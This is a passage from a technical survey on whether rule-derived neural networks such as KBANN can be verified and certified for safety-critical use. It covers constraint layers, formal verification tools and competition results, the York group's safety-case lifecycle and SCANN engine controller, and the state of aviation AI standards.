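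A special layer may not always be necessary. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) compares several ways of enforcing rules, using artificial tasks whose rules can be made easier or harder. A solver that replaces a forbidden output with the nearest permitted one, for instance by flipping as few labels as possible, did better than trainable correction layers. This seems to conflict with Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's finding that correcting outputs after training can reduce accuracy. The results may differ because their correction used a fixed formula, while the solver searches for the smallest change.

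The nearest permitted output is not always unique. An example rule set from Buleshnyi and colleagues forbids the three-label outputs 100 and 010. If the network outputs 100, the solver can flip a single label to get 000, 110 or 101, and the rules provide no basis for choosing among them.

Buleshnyi and colleagues also trained a sequential model without giving it the rules. On tasks with yes-or-no labels, it was the most accurate method and almost never broke the rules. An engineer could add a solver to such a model to guarantee that its outputs follow the rules. The solver would rarely have to intervene, so it would hardly affect accuracy.

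### When the guaranteed rule is not enough

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz present their method as an alternative to the usual ways of certifying a network. They argue that verification scales poorly and that testing cannot show that a network always satisfies its requirements. The method is a real alternative for requirements about how the output labels relate to one another, because an engineer has to check only the fixed layer, however large the trained network below it is.

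If an enforced rule is wrong, though, training cannot correct it. A network with the biologists' original promoter rules enforced at its output would still reject every promoter in Towell and Shavlik's data, no matter how many examples it was trained on. A guarantee that a network follows its rules also means little without independent grounds for those rules. The compiled network of Alsowail and colleagues cannot depart from its rules, but those rules only approximate another network.

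It is best to enforce only rules that no example could refute, such as definitions and decisions. For example, a warehouse manager can decide that a robot must never put a box on a glass table that weighs less than the box, even though some of those tables would hold it. If the rule is too cautious, the robot refuses some harmless placements but breaks nothing. Rules that describe how the world works, such as the promoter rules, are better left variable so that training can revise them.

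A more serious problem is that the rule may refer to concepts the network has to recognise for itself. The layer guarantees that "unsafe" is at least as high as the lower of the network's values for "fragile" and "heavier". If the network mistakes a glass table for a wooden one and gives "fragile" 0.1, the layer has nothing to correct, and the robot can break the table even though the rule is satisfied. Training can even encourage such mistakes through reasoning shortcuts, in which the network reaches the right answers using wrong concepts.

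Engineers can respond by basing the rule on facts from outside the network. A scale can show whether the box is heavier, and an inventory can list which tables have glass tops. Semantic probabilistic layers allow this because their rules can refer to discrete inputs as well as outputs. Where the network has to recognise something, such as a fragile table, the guarantee at least lets testers concentrate on how often the network misses it. If the scale is reliable and the network misses 1% of fragile tables, the rule can fail to protect at most that 1%, as long as the dangerous placements involve a typical mix of fragile tables.

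Finally, a layer that forces an output to obey the rule hides cases where the trained part would have broken it. If a network labels a table glass but not fragile, it has made a mistake somewhere, and the corrected output no longer shows this. *Position* proposes that developers publish violation rates alongside accuracy, and record for each output whether the system verified it, produced it with a symbolic fallback, or left it uncertified. The stacking robot could go further by putting the box on the floor and calling a person whenever the network's output conflicts with the rule.

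## Proving properties of the trained network directly

A constraint layer guarantees only the rules its designers built into it. To guarantee any other property, an engineer has to prove it from the trained weights. Such a proof is possible whether or not the weights began as rules, so the question for a knowledge-based network is whether starting from rules makes the proof easier.

### The verification problem

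A verification problem consists of a network f with fixed weights, a set X of inputs, and a property P that relates inputs to outputs. The task is to show that

P(x, f(x)) holds for every x in X

or to find a counterexample, an input in X for which P fails. For the stacking robot, X could contain every input with "glass top" and "heavier" at 1 and all other inputs anywhere between 0 and 1. P could require the "unsafe" output to be above ½.

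Verification tools usually look for a counterexample to a property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between such tools. Each specification in the contest describes what counts as a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description.

The difficulty depends on both X and the network. Many of the contest's problems are local, such as whether tiny changes to one image can change its classification. The robot's rule about glass tables covers a much larger set of inputs. A proof for all values between 0 and 1 also covers yes-or-no facts, but a counterexample with "cracked" at 0.4 is irrelevant if a table is either cracked or not.

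### A bound on one rule unit

Suppose an expert writes the rule `A :- B, C, D, not E`. KBANN gives the links from B, C, D and E weights of 4, 4, 4 and −4, and gives unit A a bias of 10. Training then changes the weights to 3.6, 4.3, 2.9 and −3.8, and the bias to 9.1. An engineer wants to prove that A still needs D, meaning that A's activation stays below ½ whenever D is 0.

The worst case has every input with a positive weight at its largest value and every input with a negative weight at its smallest. With D at 0, the result is

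3.6 × 1 + 4.3 × 1 + 2.9 × 0 − 3.8 × 0 − 9.1 = −1.2

The net input is always at least 1.2 below the bias, so A's activation never exceeds 0.23.

KBANN also adds links that no rule asked for, and training can raise their weights from 0. If some of them have reached 0.7, the bound changes:

| Added links of weight 0.7 | Largest net input − bias | Largest activation of A |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1.2 | 0.23 |
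| one | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| two | 0.2 | 0.55 |

With two such links the proof fails, and the network does violate the property if the inputs can vary independently. When B, C and both added inputs are 1 and D and E are 0, A is active without D. If the two added inputs cannot both be 1, like "A at position −20" and "G at position −20" in a DNA sequence, no real sequence produces this case. The engineer can then add that restriction to X and get back to −0.5.

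Much weaker links can have the same effect if there are enough of them. A hundred added links of weight 0.01 use up 1.0 of the 1.2 available, so the proof still holds, but at 0.02 each they use up 2.0 and it fails.

In the promoter network, even small weights on such links can defeat the proof. With the starting weights, one wrong letter in `TTGAC` leaves the total input to that pattern's unit short of its bias by 2. If the largest added weight at each of the other 53 positions averages 0.04, those weights can add about 2.1, and an engineer can no longer prove that the unit requires all five letters. Adding links between layers helps learning but makes simple proofs harder. An engineer could delete the weakest links after training and verify what remains, provided that the smaller network is the one deployed.

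The calculation also assumed that D is a fact. If D is a rule unit, "false" only means that its activation is below 0.5, and an activation just below 0.5 would contribute almost 1.45, more than the 1.2 available. The engineer would first have to prove that D stays below 0.41, or below 0.17 if A has one added link of weight 0.7.

### Passing bounds through the layers

Interval bound propagation repeats this calculation for every unit. From the smallest and largest value of each input, it computes the smallest and largest net input of each unit in the first layer. Because the logistic function always rises, applying it to both ends gives the range of the unit's activation. Those ranges become the inputs to the next layer, and so on up to the output. Thrun's validity-interval analysis uses the same kind of range but narrows it by working both forward and backward through the network.

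Like that analysis, interval propagation is sound, meaning it never proves a false property, but it can miss a true one. Suppose units U and V both depend on a single input x, each with a weight of 4 and a bias of 2. Their activations are always equal and lie between 0.12 and 0.88. An output unit has weights of 4 from U and −4 from V and a bias of 2, so the two contributions cancel and its activation is always 0.12. Interval propagation combines the largest U with the smallest V, which can't occur together, and gets an upper bound of 0.74.

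Splitting the input range solves this. For x between 0 and 0.5, U is at most 0.5 and V is at least 0.12, so the output's net input is at least 0.48 below its bias. The same margin holds for x between 0.5 and 1. The output stays below ½ on both halves, which together cover every x. Branch and bound automates this by computing bounds, discarding the parts of the problem they settle, and splitting the rest.

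Another improvement is to bound each unit by linear functions of the inputs instead of by two numbers, which keeps some of the cancellation between U and V. The leading tools combine these bounds with splitting.

### Complete search and its cost

ReLU units allow an exact search for counterexamples, because each unit is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its net input. Once the search fixes every unit's state, the network is linear, and linear programming can determine whether a counterexample exists with those states. If n units could be in either state, there may be 2ⁿ combinations to check.

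Reluplex, an algorithm by Guy Katz and colleagues, tries to avoid most case splits. As *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, it first solves the linear constraints while ignoring the ReLUs. If they have no solution, the property is proved. Otherwise, the algorithm repairs a unit whose output doesn't match its input, then solves the linear constraints again, since the repair may have broken one. If it has to repair the same unit too many times, it splits the problem into two cases, with that unit on or off. If a solution to the linear constraints also satisfies every ReLU, it is a counterexample and the search can stop early, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) treats Reluplex as a form of branch and bound, with the split as its branching rule.

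*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) shows that deciding whether a counterexample exists to even a simple property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, which matches Wurm's result for checking extracted rules.

Networks built from rules can have this difficulty too, because KBANN can turn a logical formula into a network, as Wurm's proof does. For a formula made of clauses such as "x or not y or z", an expert could write one rule for each alternative in a clause, and a final rule that requires all the clauses. With a large enough ω, some combination of facts then raises the output above ½ exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Some knowledge-based networks are therefore hard to verify even before training.

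Problems that are hard in the worst case can still be manageable at moderate sizes. One benchmark in the 2026 contest encodes 100 random formulas, with up to 100 variables each, as ReLU networks, and four tools solved all 100.

### What changes for logistic units

KBANN's logistic units are not exactly linear over any range of net input, so splitting the range never makes the network linear. Verifiers instead enclose each unit's curve between two straight lines and split the range where the lines are too far apart. Enough splitting will prove any property that holds with some margin, but it may take too long. If every fact is either 0 or 1, a complete search is also possible, because a single forward pass gives the answer once all the facts are fixed. For the promoter network, this is practical only if the bounds rule out nearly all possible sequences, many at a time.

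Fewer verifiers accept logistic units, too. Several, including Reluplex, were designed for ReLU networks. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest, and PyRAT, which came third, also accept logistic units, usually under the name "sigmoid". One benchmark uses a network with both kinds of unit and hundreds of thousands of weights. Six tools solved all 72 of its problems, so logistic units are not an obstacle in themselves.

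### What the rules could contribute

The names of rule units can help an engineer divide a proof into parts. With its original weights, the robot's "unsafe" unit is above ½ exactly when "fragile" is, provided that "heavier" is 1. The engineer can first prove that a glass top always raises "fragile" above ½, then that "fragile" and "heavier" together raise "unsafe" above ½. Each proof concerns only part of the network. An engineer could also divide a proof about an ordinary network, but its hidden units have no names to guide the choice of intermediate claim.

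The combined proof holds whatever the unit called "fragile" represents, because it uses the unit's activation only as an intermediate step between the inputs and the output. This is an advantage over extracting rules from the network, which depends on the names being right. But the proof does not establish that the network recognises fragile tables, since it shows only that the unit responds to glass tops.

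Engineers can also use the rules to decide what to prove. A typical requirement already reads like a rule. For example, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, want to guarantee that a motion predictor for highway driving never suggests moving to the right lane when another vehicle is on the right. But the expert's rules can't all serve as specifications, because training is meant to correct some of them. An engineer might still prove that a trained promoter network accepts every sequence that the original rules accept, but not that it accepts only those sequences, because any network that recognises the promoters in Towell and Shavlik's data must accept some that the rules reject. This advantage isn't specific to knowledge-based networks, since an engineer can check the same rules on any network with the same inputs and outputs.

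Sparse links would make the bounds tighter, because each link adds uncertainty. But KBANN loses most of this benefit, except for definitional rules, when it fully connects neighbouring layers. The contest includes a benchmark of two-level lattice networks, which are deliberately structured and have weight matrices that are mostly zeros. Specialised algorithms can verify them quickly, and several general tools solved all 32 problems, including some on networks with tens of millions of parameters. But these networks have only two inputs, which also makes them much easier to verify than a network with 228.

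Rule units may also make verification easier because they start out well away from their thresholds. A unit that stays close to 0 or close to 1 throughout X passes a narrow range of values to the next layer. Evidence from ReLU networks suggests that this matters. ReluSplitter, a program, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has fewer units that stay on or stay off throughout X, and verification becomes harder. The difficulty therefore depends on how the weights represent the function as well as on the function itself. This evidence doesn't show whether rule-derived weights remain favourable after training.

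An experiment could test whether starting from rules makes a network easier to verify. Researchers would train two networks with the same units and links on the same data, one starting from rules and the other from random weights. Towell and Shavlik's "structure-only" networks, which have the layout of the rules but not their weights, would be a suitable control. Once both networks had reached similar accuracy, the researchers would use the same tool to try to prove the same properties of each, and compare success rates and running times. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe makes this comparison. The closest uses image classifiers of a single design trained in three ways, two of which aim to make verification easier, but none of the three uses rules.

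### Networks as specifications

A rule about glass tables is easy to state if "glass top" is an input. If the input is a photograph, nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a glass top. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, let a second network define the condition. Their example is a car that must slow down when it sees a stop sign. If f is the network that drives and g is one trained separately to detect stop signs, the property becomes

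if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

The verifier translates both networks into constraints on the same image x and looks for an image that violates the property. Xie and colleagues built their tool on Marabou, a solver for ReLU networks.

They tested it on 2,200 problems involving handwritten digits and traffic signs, using very small networks. The traffic-sign images were 16 × 16 pixels, and the largest networks used on them had three hidden layers of 35 units. One property required the main network to name the same sign whenever the detector recognised a particular sign. The tool proved this for all the traffic-sign networks. For the digits, it found counterexamples to the same property in every problem except one, where it ran out of time.

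For the other two properties, it found counterexamples every time. One property required confident answers on inputs that resemble the training data. The other required two differently trained networks to give nearly equal outputs for every input. An engineer faces the same kind of problem when trying to show that a network compiled from extracted rules matches the original. So the failures suggest that similar training alone won't produce a provable match. Xie and colleagues point out that they had not trained any of the networks to satisfy the properties.

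A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the detector. If g and f both miss the same stop sign, the property still holds, and it holds trivially if g never outputs "yes". Xie and colleagues recommend training the detector on different data, preferably with a different architecture, to make shared mistakes less likely.

### Networks that feed into rules

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, study systems in which networks estimate the probabilities of some concepts and fixed rules combine them. In their driving example, one network looks for red lights and cars ahead, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. If the networks give "brake" 0.7, "accelerate" 0.3, "red light" 0.6 and "car in front" 0.8, the rule holds with probability

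0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.724

Verification means checking whether this probability stays above ½ when every pixel may change slightly. Even if the exact range of each network output is known, finding the exact range of the probability can require checking every combination of smallest and largest values, 2ⁿ for n outputs. Manginas and colleagues avoid this by joining the networks and the rules into a single graph of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, then running interval bound propagation through the whole graph.

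They compared this shortcut with a slower method that handles the rules exactly, on a task where a system reads several handwritten digits and adds them up. With two digits, both methods proved 90.6% of the cases robust. With five digits, the shortcut proved 76.7% and the slower method 78.3%. When they allowed larger changes to the pixels, the slower method could not finish a single five-digit case in 72 hours. Marabou needed an average of 314 seconds per image to verify the digit-reading network alone, without any rules.

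The driving test used 240 × 320 colour images and two networks with six layers each. Each image took about 0.09 seconds to check, but the results depended strongly on how much the pixels could change:

| Largest change to any pixel value | Test images proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph. The bounds may be too loose, so the 0% doesn't mean that such changes would break the rule. These proofs also don't cover rain or glare. The rule checks only whether the two networks agree, so it is satisfied even if one misses a red light and the other accelerates.

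Research has since moved to larger systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, cites work on verifying behaviour trees, which organise a robot's decisions, and on bounding a perception system's errors according to the situation. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) cautions that guarantees for neural networks still often depend on simplified assumptions or a lot of computation.

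### What current verifiers can handle

The main part of the 2026 contest had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on some of the benchmarks show how little the size of a network determines the difficulty:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
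| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of image | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A huge network can be easy to verify if the input set X is small, as in the VGG-16 problems that change only a single pixel. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLU units each and were a test case for Reluplex in 2017. Verification times then ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

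The sentence classifiers are the most useful comparison for KBANN because they are about as large as the 3,000-link promoter network. They have 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, and their weights did not come from rules. Each problem is to determine whether a network gives the right answer throughout a region that contains many rewordings of one sentence. Two tools solved each of the 1,080 problems within 20 seconds, so ordinary networks of this size can be practical to verify without rules, at least for properties like these. The larger obstacle was that 61% of the properties were false, even though the developers had trained the networks to satisfy them.

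Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded an incorrect result or a missing counterexample 94 times for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and once for α,β-CROWN. They recorded none for Vibecheck, the runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Some mistakes come from rounding. A proof may assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with limited precision, so an answer very close to a threshold can differ between computers. A margin like the 0.5 in the unit A example protects against this.

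False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples, which anyone can test by running the network. The contest usually exposes a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks because nobody found a counterexample. The benchmark's developers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, and they say it may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that others can check. A certification authority could then check the proof without trusting the tool that produced it.

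## The safety case for a network built from rules

A proof about a trained network covers only the property someone chose to state. Engineers use hazard analysis to find out which properties matter, working out how a system could cause harm and what would prevent it. The fourth premise of the certification argument is that they can analyze the rules this way and apply the results to the network. Kurd and Kelly, with their York colleague Jim Austin, made the most explicit attempt to show how to do this in a series of papers from 2003 to 2007.

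Industry already used neural networks in medicine, defence and process control, but mostly to give advice rather than make the final decision. Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007), in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, attribute this to the lack of a compelling safety argument. They report that IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems, allowed neural networks only at its lowest safety integrity level.

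### Four criteria

In 2003, Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, drew the outline of a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, which lays out an argument as a tree of claims. The claim at the top is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in a safety-critical setting. Four claims support it:

| Criterion | What it requires | A fault it covers |
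|---|---|---|
| Function | The network's mapping from inputs to outputs is safe | A wrong weight or a missing link |
| Learning | Behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so further learning does not spoil an answer that was safe | A weight change that makes a safe output hazardous |
| Inputs | The network tolerates faulty inputs | A reading outside the range the network was built for |
| Outputs | The network produces no hazardous output, whatever the input | An output beyond a safe limit |

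The first criterion changed from requiring the function to be "correctly mapped" in the 2003 paper to requiring it to be "safely mapped" in the 2007 paper. The new wording suits neural networks better, because developers usually train a network when nobody can completely specify the correct function. Both versions allow the network to cover only part of the task. For example, a stacking robot that judges only wooden tables and refers all others to a person could satisfy the criteria, provided that engineers have dealt with the hazards of the part it covers.

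Rules matter mainly for the first two criteria, where Kurd and Kelly want engineers to analyse the inside of the network. The last two depend little on rules. Kurd and Kelly treat tolerance of faulty inputs as optional where the application can guarantee good ones, and they suggest meeting the output criterion with monitors or fixed limits on the output, which would work on any network.

The learning criterion is hard to meet for a network trained by backpropagation. When training raises a weight to correct one example, it can change the answer to every other input that uses the same link. A trained promoter network must change many of its original answers, which the criterion permits as long as no safe answer becomes hazardous. But someone has to know which answers were safe and check that they still are.

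Kurd, Kelly and Austin list ways a network can fail and match each to a criterion, to argue that the criteria are complete. The failures include running out of memory because training added units, and producing its output too late. None of the criteria directly concerns the training data, although Kurd and Kelly recognise how hard it is to choose a limited set of examples that represents the desired function.

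### Process and product

A safety case can argue from process (how developers built the system) or from product (what the system does). A process argument might cite two engineers' review of the training code, while a product argument might present an analysis showing that the network flags every placement of a heavier box on a glass table. Kurd, Kelly and Austin consider process arguments weak on their own, because a careful team can follow every procedure and still build a dangerous network. They criticise a 1996 proposal for certifying neural networks, which Austin co-wrote, for relying too heavily on process. Many of its requirements concerned team management and coding, and it didn't explain how meeting them made the network's behaviour safer.

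Good test results don't satisfy the York group either. Other researchers had trained several networks in different ways for the same task and combined their outputs, which brought the error rate very low. The group objected that engineers could still analyse each network only as a black box.

They therefore looked for a network whose parts have a readable meaning, and chose what they call "hybrid" networks, including KBANN. However, an analysis of rules extracted from such a network applies to the product only to the extent that the rules and the running network agree.

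### The W-shaped lifecycle

The York lifecycle has three levels: a symbolic level, where people read and edit rules; a neural level, where training takes place; and a translation level between them. Development goes from the rules down to the network and back up twice, tracing a W. The table uses standard safety engineering abbreviations for preliminary hazard identification (PHI), functional hazard analysis (FHA) and preliminary system safety assessment (PSSA).

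| Stage | What happens | Hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rules | Experts write down what they know, knowing it is incomplete | PHI lists possible hazards; FHA examines how the rules could lead to them |
| Insertion | A translation algorithm such as KBANN's builds the network | none |
| Dynamic learning | Training changes weights and may add units for new rules | PSSA examines extracted rules between rounds of training |
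| Extraction | Engineers obtain the refined rules | FHA decides which further changes would be acceptable |
| Revision and reinsertion | Experts edit the rules and build them into a network again, with limits on learning | The limits come from the second FHA |
| Static learning | Training adjusts the network within those limits, without new units or links, possibly in service | The limits stay in force |
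| Later extraction | Engineers read out the adapted rules for maintenance | none specified |

For the stacking robot, PHI might identify a heavy box on a fragile table beside a walkway as a hazard. In FHA, the engineers then examine how each of the experts' rules could contribute to that hazard. The rule `unsafe :- fragile, heavier` is critical, so they may collect extra training examples for it. They may also add a new rule to prevent a particular hazard.

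The best reason to think that readable rules help with safety is that they let an engineer object to a pattern that the data support. Suppose every collapsed table in the training data stood near a door, and after some training the engineers extract `unsafe :- fragile, heavier, near_door`. A test set from the same warehouse would not expose the mistake, but a person reading the rule would probably notice it. In the PSSA, the engineers can delete the extra condition by hand, or collect examples away from the door and continue training.

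The PSSA can find only problems that appear in the extracted rules, and the rules Towell and Shavlik extracted from their promoter networks reproduced few of the networks' errors.

Reinsertion offers a way round this problem, although Kurd, Kelly and Austin don't present it as one. Once experts have edited the extracted rules and translated them into a new network, any mismatch between the rules and the old network no longer matters. The new network computes the edited rules exactly if the developers choose ω large enough for that set of rules. The argument then requires an exact second translation and limits that keep the hazard analysis valid while static learning continues, but not faithful extraction before deployment. The new network also has to perform well enough, which isn't guaranteed because reinsertion discards whatever extraction missed, including useful knowledge.

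### Adding, removing and inverting antecedents

To set those limits, the second FHA has to consider how the rules might change in future. In the version based on KBANN, engineers ask what would happen if learning added an antecedent to a rule, removed one or inverted one. The answer depends on what the conclusion is for. The table compares the robot's warning rule with another rule that lets its arm move, assuming that each is the only rule for its conclusion:

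| Change | `unsafe :- fragile, heavier.` | `move :- path_clear, grip_firm.` |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedent added | Misses dangerous placements where the new condition is false | Moves less often than it could |
| Antecedent removed | Flags harmless placements | Without `path_clear`, can move towards a person |
| Antecedent inverted | With `not heavier`, misses heavy boxes and flags light ones | With `not path_clear`, moves only when something is in the way |

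Adding a condition is dangerous for the warning but harmless for the movement rule, while removing one has the opposite effect. Engineers can't, then, apply one policy, such as "never remove a condition", to every rule. If another rule negates the changed rule's conclusion, as in "not unsafe", they also have to trace the change's effects through that rule.

This works for a handful of short rules but becomes unwieldy in a network like the promoter network. The pattern `TTGAC` has five antecedents, and its unit has links from 223 other inputs. Training could remove or invert any of the five, or add any of the others in plain or negated form, which makes 456 possible single changes to one rule and more than 100,000 pairs of changes. Training also changes weights gradually, and many small changes can together have the effect of a new antecedent even if none of them looks like one.

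Limits on the weights handle this better than a list of permitted edits. With ω = 4, the robot's "unsafe" unit has two weights of 4 and a bias of 6. Suppose static learning must keep both weights at 4 or above, the bias at 7 or below, and the weights on all other links at 0 or above. When "fragile" and "heavier" are both 1, the net input then exceeds the bias by at least

4 + 4 − 7 = 1

so the unit's activation is at least 0.73 for every permitted setting of the weights. Learning can still make the robot more cautious, for example by treating three legs as a danger sign. It can weaken the warning about a heavy box on a fragile table, from an activation of 0.88 to 0.73, but it can never switch the warning off.

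The limits also prevent the robot from learning genuine exceptions. If a new kind of glass table turns out to be strong enough, only the engineers can change the limits. Kurd and Kelly warned from the start that limits which make a safety argument possible could constrain the network's performance too much.

### The fuzzy model, SCANN

KBANN's units represent yes-or-no conclusions, which suits classification. A controller has to produce numbers, such as a valve angle, and these should not jump when an input changes slightly. The York group developed the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN) for this purpose. Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, describe it as a constrained version of the existing fuzzy self-organising map.

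In an ordinary self-organising map, each unit represents a typical pattern of inputs, and training moves these patterns towards the data. The fuzzy version attaches a rule to each unit. A fuzzy condition such as "the speed is high" can be partly true, so several rules can apply at once, each to some degree. Training can set the numbers in the rules from data while keeping the rules readable.

A simplified controller with invented numbers shows how limits on such rules can limit the output. It sets the angle of a vane from the speed of an engine's compressor:

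- If the speed is medium, set the angle to 20°.
- If the speed is high, set the angle to 8°.

"Medium" is fully true at 70% speed and "high" at 90%, and in between each changes steadily. At 75%, "medium" is 0.75 true and "high" is 0.25 true. The controller takes the weighted average:

0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 8 = 17°

Suppose the hazard analysis lets learning move the first angle only between 18° and 22°, and the second only between 5° and 10°. At 75% speed the output must then lie between 14.75° and 19°, whatever data the network learns from. The limits also prevent sudden jumps, because between 70% and 90% speed the angle can change by at most 17°, or 0.85° for each percentage point of speed.

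The conditions, like the angles, need limits. If learning could narrow "medium" and "high" until neither applied at 80%, the controller would have no rule to follow there. Safety engineers call a missing output an omission and an output that should not occur a commission. In *Exploiting Safety Constraints in Fuzzy Self-organising Maps for Safety Critical Applications*, Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2004) likewise derive the constraints on SCANN's behaviour from safety requirements and hazard analysis.

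This guarantee by construction comes from the limits, not the rules, although the rules help people choose the limits. An engine specialist can judge whether 22° is acceptable at medium speed, but would struggle to judge whether a weight of 0.37 on an unnamed hidden unit is acceptable.

### The gas-turbine study

The main demonstration was a jet engine controller that adapts as the engine wears. In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) took a SCANN through the lifecycle for this controller. They ran it in simulation on an engine model and reported that it could adapt to degradation and was more cost-efficient than conventional approaches. Because the results come from a model, they do not establish how safe the controller would be in a real aircraft.

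*Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, 2009) describes the hazard of engine surge, in which violent pulsations of air pass through the engine and can destroy it or cause it to lose thrust. Engineers keep a surge margin, a distance between the engine's operating point and the point where surge begins. SCANN's limits had to keep the controller's behaviour within requirements such as this margin.

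The limits stay fixed while the controller learns, but the right limits depend on the situation. These are some of the engine objectives that Kurd and colleagues compare:

| Quantity | Normal operation | Avoiding a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pressure surge margin | 6.6% | 1% |
| High-pressure surge margin | 6.6% | 1% |
| Turbine blade temperature | 813 °C | 1,730 °C |

Running the blades that hot would be reckless in normal flight, but it may be the right decision if the alternative is hitting another aircraft. A controller confined to the normal limits would obey its safety constraints but could contribute to the crash. Kurd and colleagues conclude that under unexpected conditions the limits "may instantly become invalid", and the safety argument then fails too.

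They also report that engineers cannot practically work out such limits for controllers with several inputs. This is probably because each rule needs limits that somebody can justify, and the number of rules grows quickly with the number of inputs. With five fuzzy values for each input and a rule for every combination, one input needs 5 rules, three need 125 and five need 3,125. An engine also has several controllers that affect one another, so engineers can't analyse each in isolation.

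Kurd and colleagues proposed letting the system revise its own limits in flight. Software would rank the current risks and set new objectives. A genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by repeatedly selecting and varying them, would then search for new controller rules. The system would test each candidate on a detailed model of the engine before using it and smooth the transition from the old rules to the new.

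In that proposal, the engine model does much of what the fixed limits did. If the model is wrong, the system may approve a dangerous controller. Kurd and colleagues say that even a minute change in the engine can significantly reduce the model's accuracy, so other software would have to keep correcting it during flight. The safety case would have to cover that software too. They illustrated the selection step with a computer model of a Rolls-Royce engine, and wrote that "much work remains" before the solution is complete.

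### How far the York work got

The York group showed that engineers can follow the lifecycle for a realistic controller, and that a constrained network can run in an engine simulation. The KBANN version is less developed. The 2007 description of the lifecycle lists several "potential safety arguments" and leaves their full assessment to other work.

The group uses "certified learning" to mean learning that a SCANN's limits are meant to make certifiable. The phrase can mislead, because the York papers don't report any authority approving a SCANN. In 2009 Kurd and colleagues were still describing forms of argument that certification would need.

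The 2007 paper also did not measure whether rules help engineers find hazards. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in several trained networks, then giving one group of engineers the extracted rules and another only the usual test tools. If the first group found more of the faults, including those that extraction had made less clear, the result would directly support the fourth premise. The near_door example is plausible, but it cannot replace such a trial.

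### Where aviation guidance stands

Aviation is the field closest to the York case study, and its authorities have not finished their rules for machine learning. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is responsible for these rules. It published the second issue of its concept paper on AI in March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The concept paper gives guidance on EASA's first two levels of machine-learning application, in which the system assists people or works together with them.

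EASA then published a formal proposal for rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reported a three-month consultation and a plan for a second proposal in 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In its paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described the third issue of the concept paper as proposed.

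Industry is writing a separate standard. SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish many of the standards that aircraft developers follow, set up a joint committee in 2019. In its first report, the committee concluded that existing aeronautical standards were not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, according to Warwick in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*. The standard, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324, has taken longer than planned. In August 2025, the two organizations were aiming for June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

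The York group believed that standards were moving away from arguments based on process, but EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) calls the draft a "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI". A developer will probably need to document the process as well as argue from the product, and the rules in a KBANN network do not reduce that work.

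Outside aviation, ISO and IEC published a technical report on functional safety and AI systems, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. The report sorts AI technologies partly by whether existing safety standards can cover them. A frozen KBANN network with yes-or-no inputs is plausibly among the easier cases, since engineers can treat it as an unusual way to run a set of rules. That reasoning no longer applies once training has changed the weights. The report sets no requirements that a product could meet, but ISO and IEC have been working on a technical specification, TS 22440, that is meant to set them.

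### What a rule-derived network would still have to show

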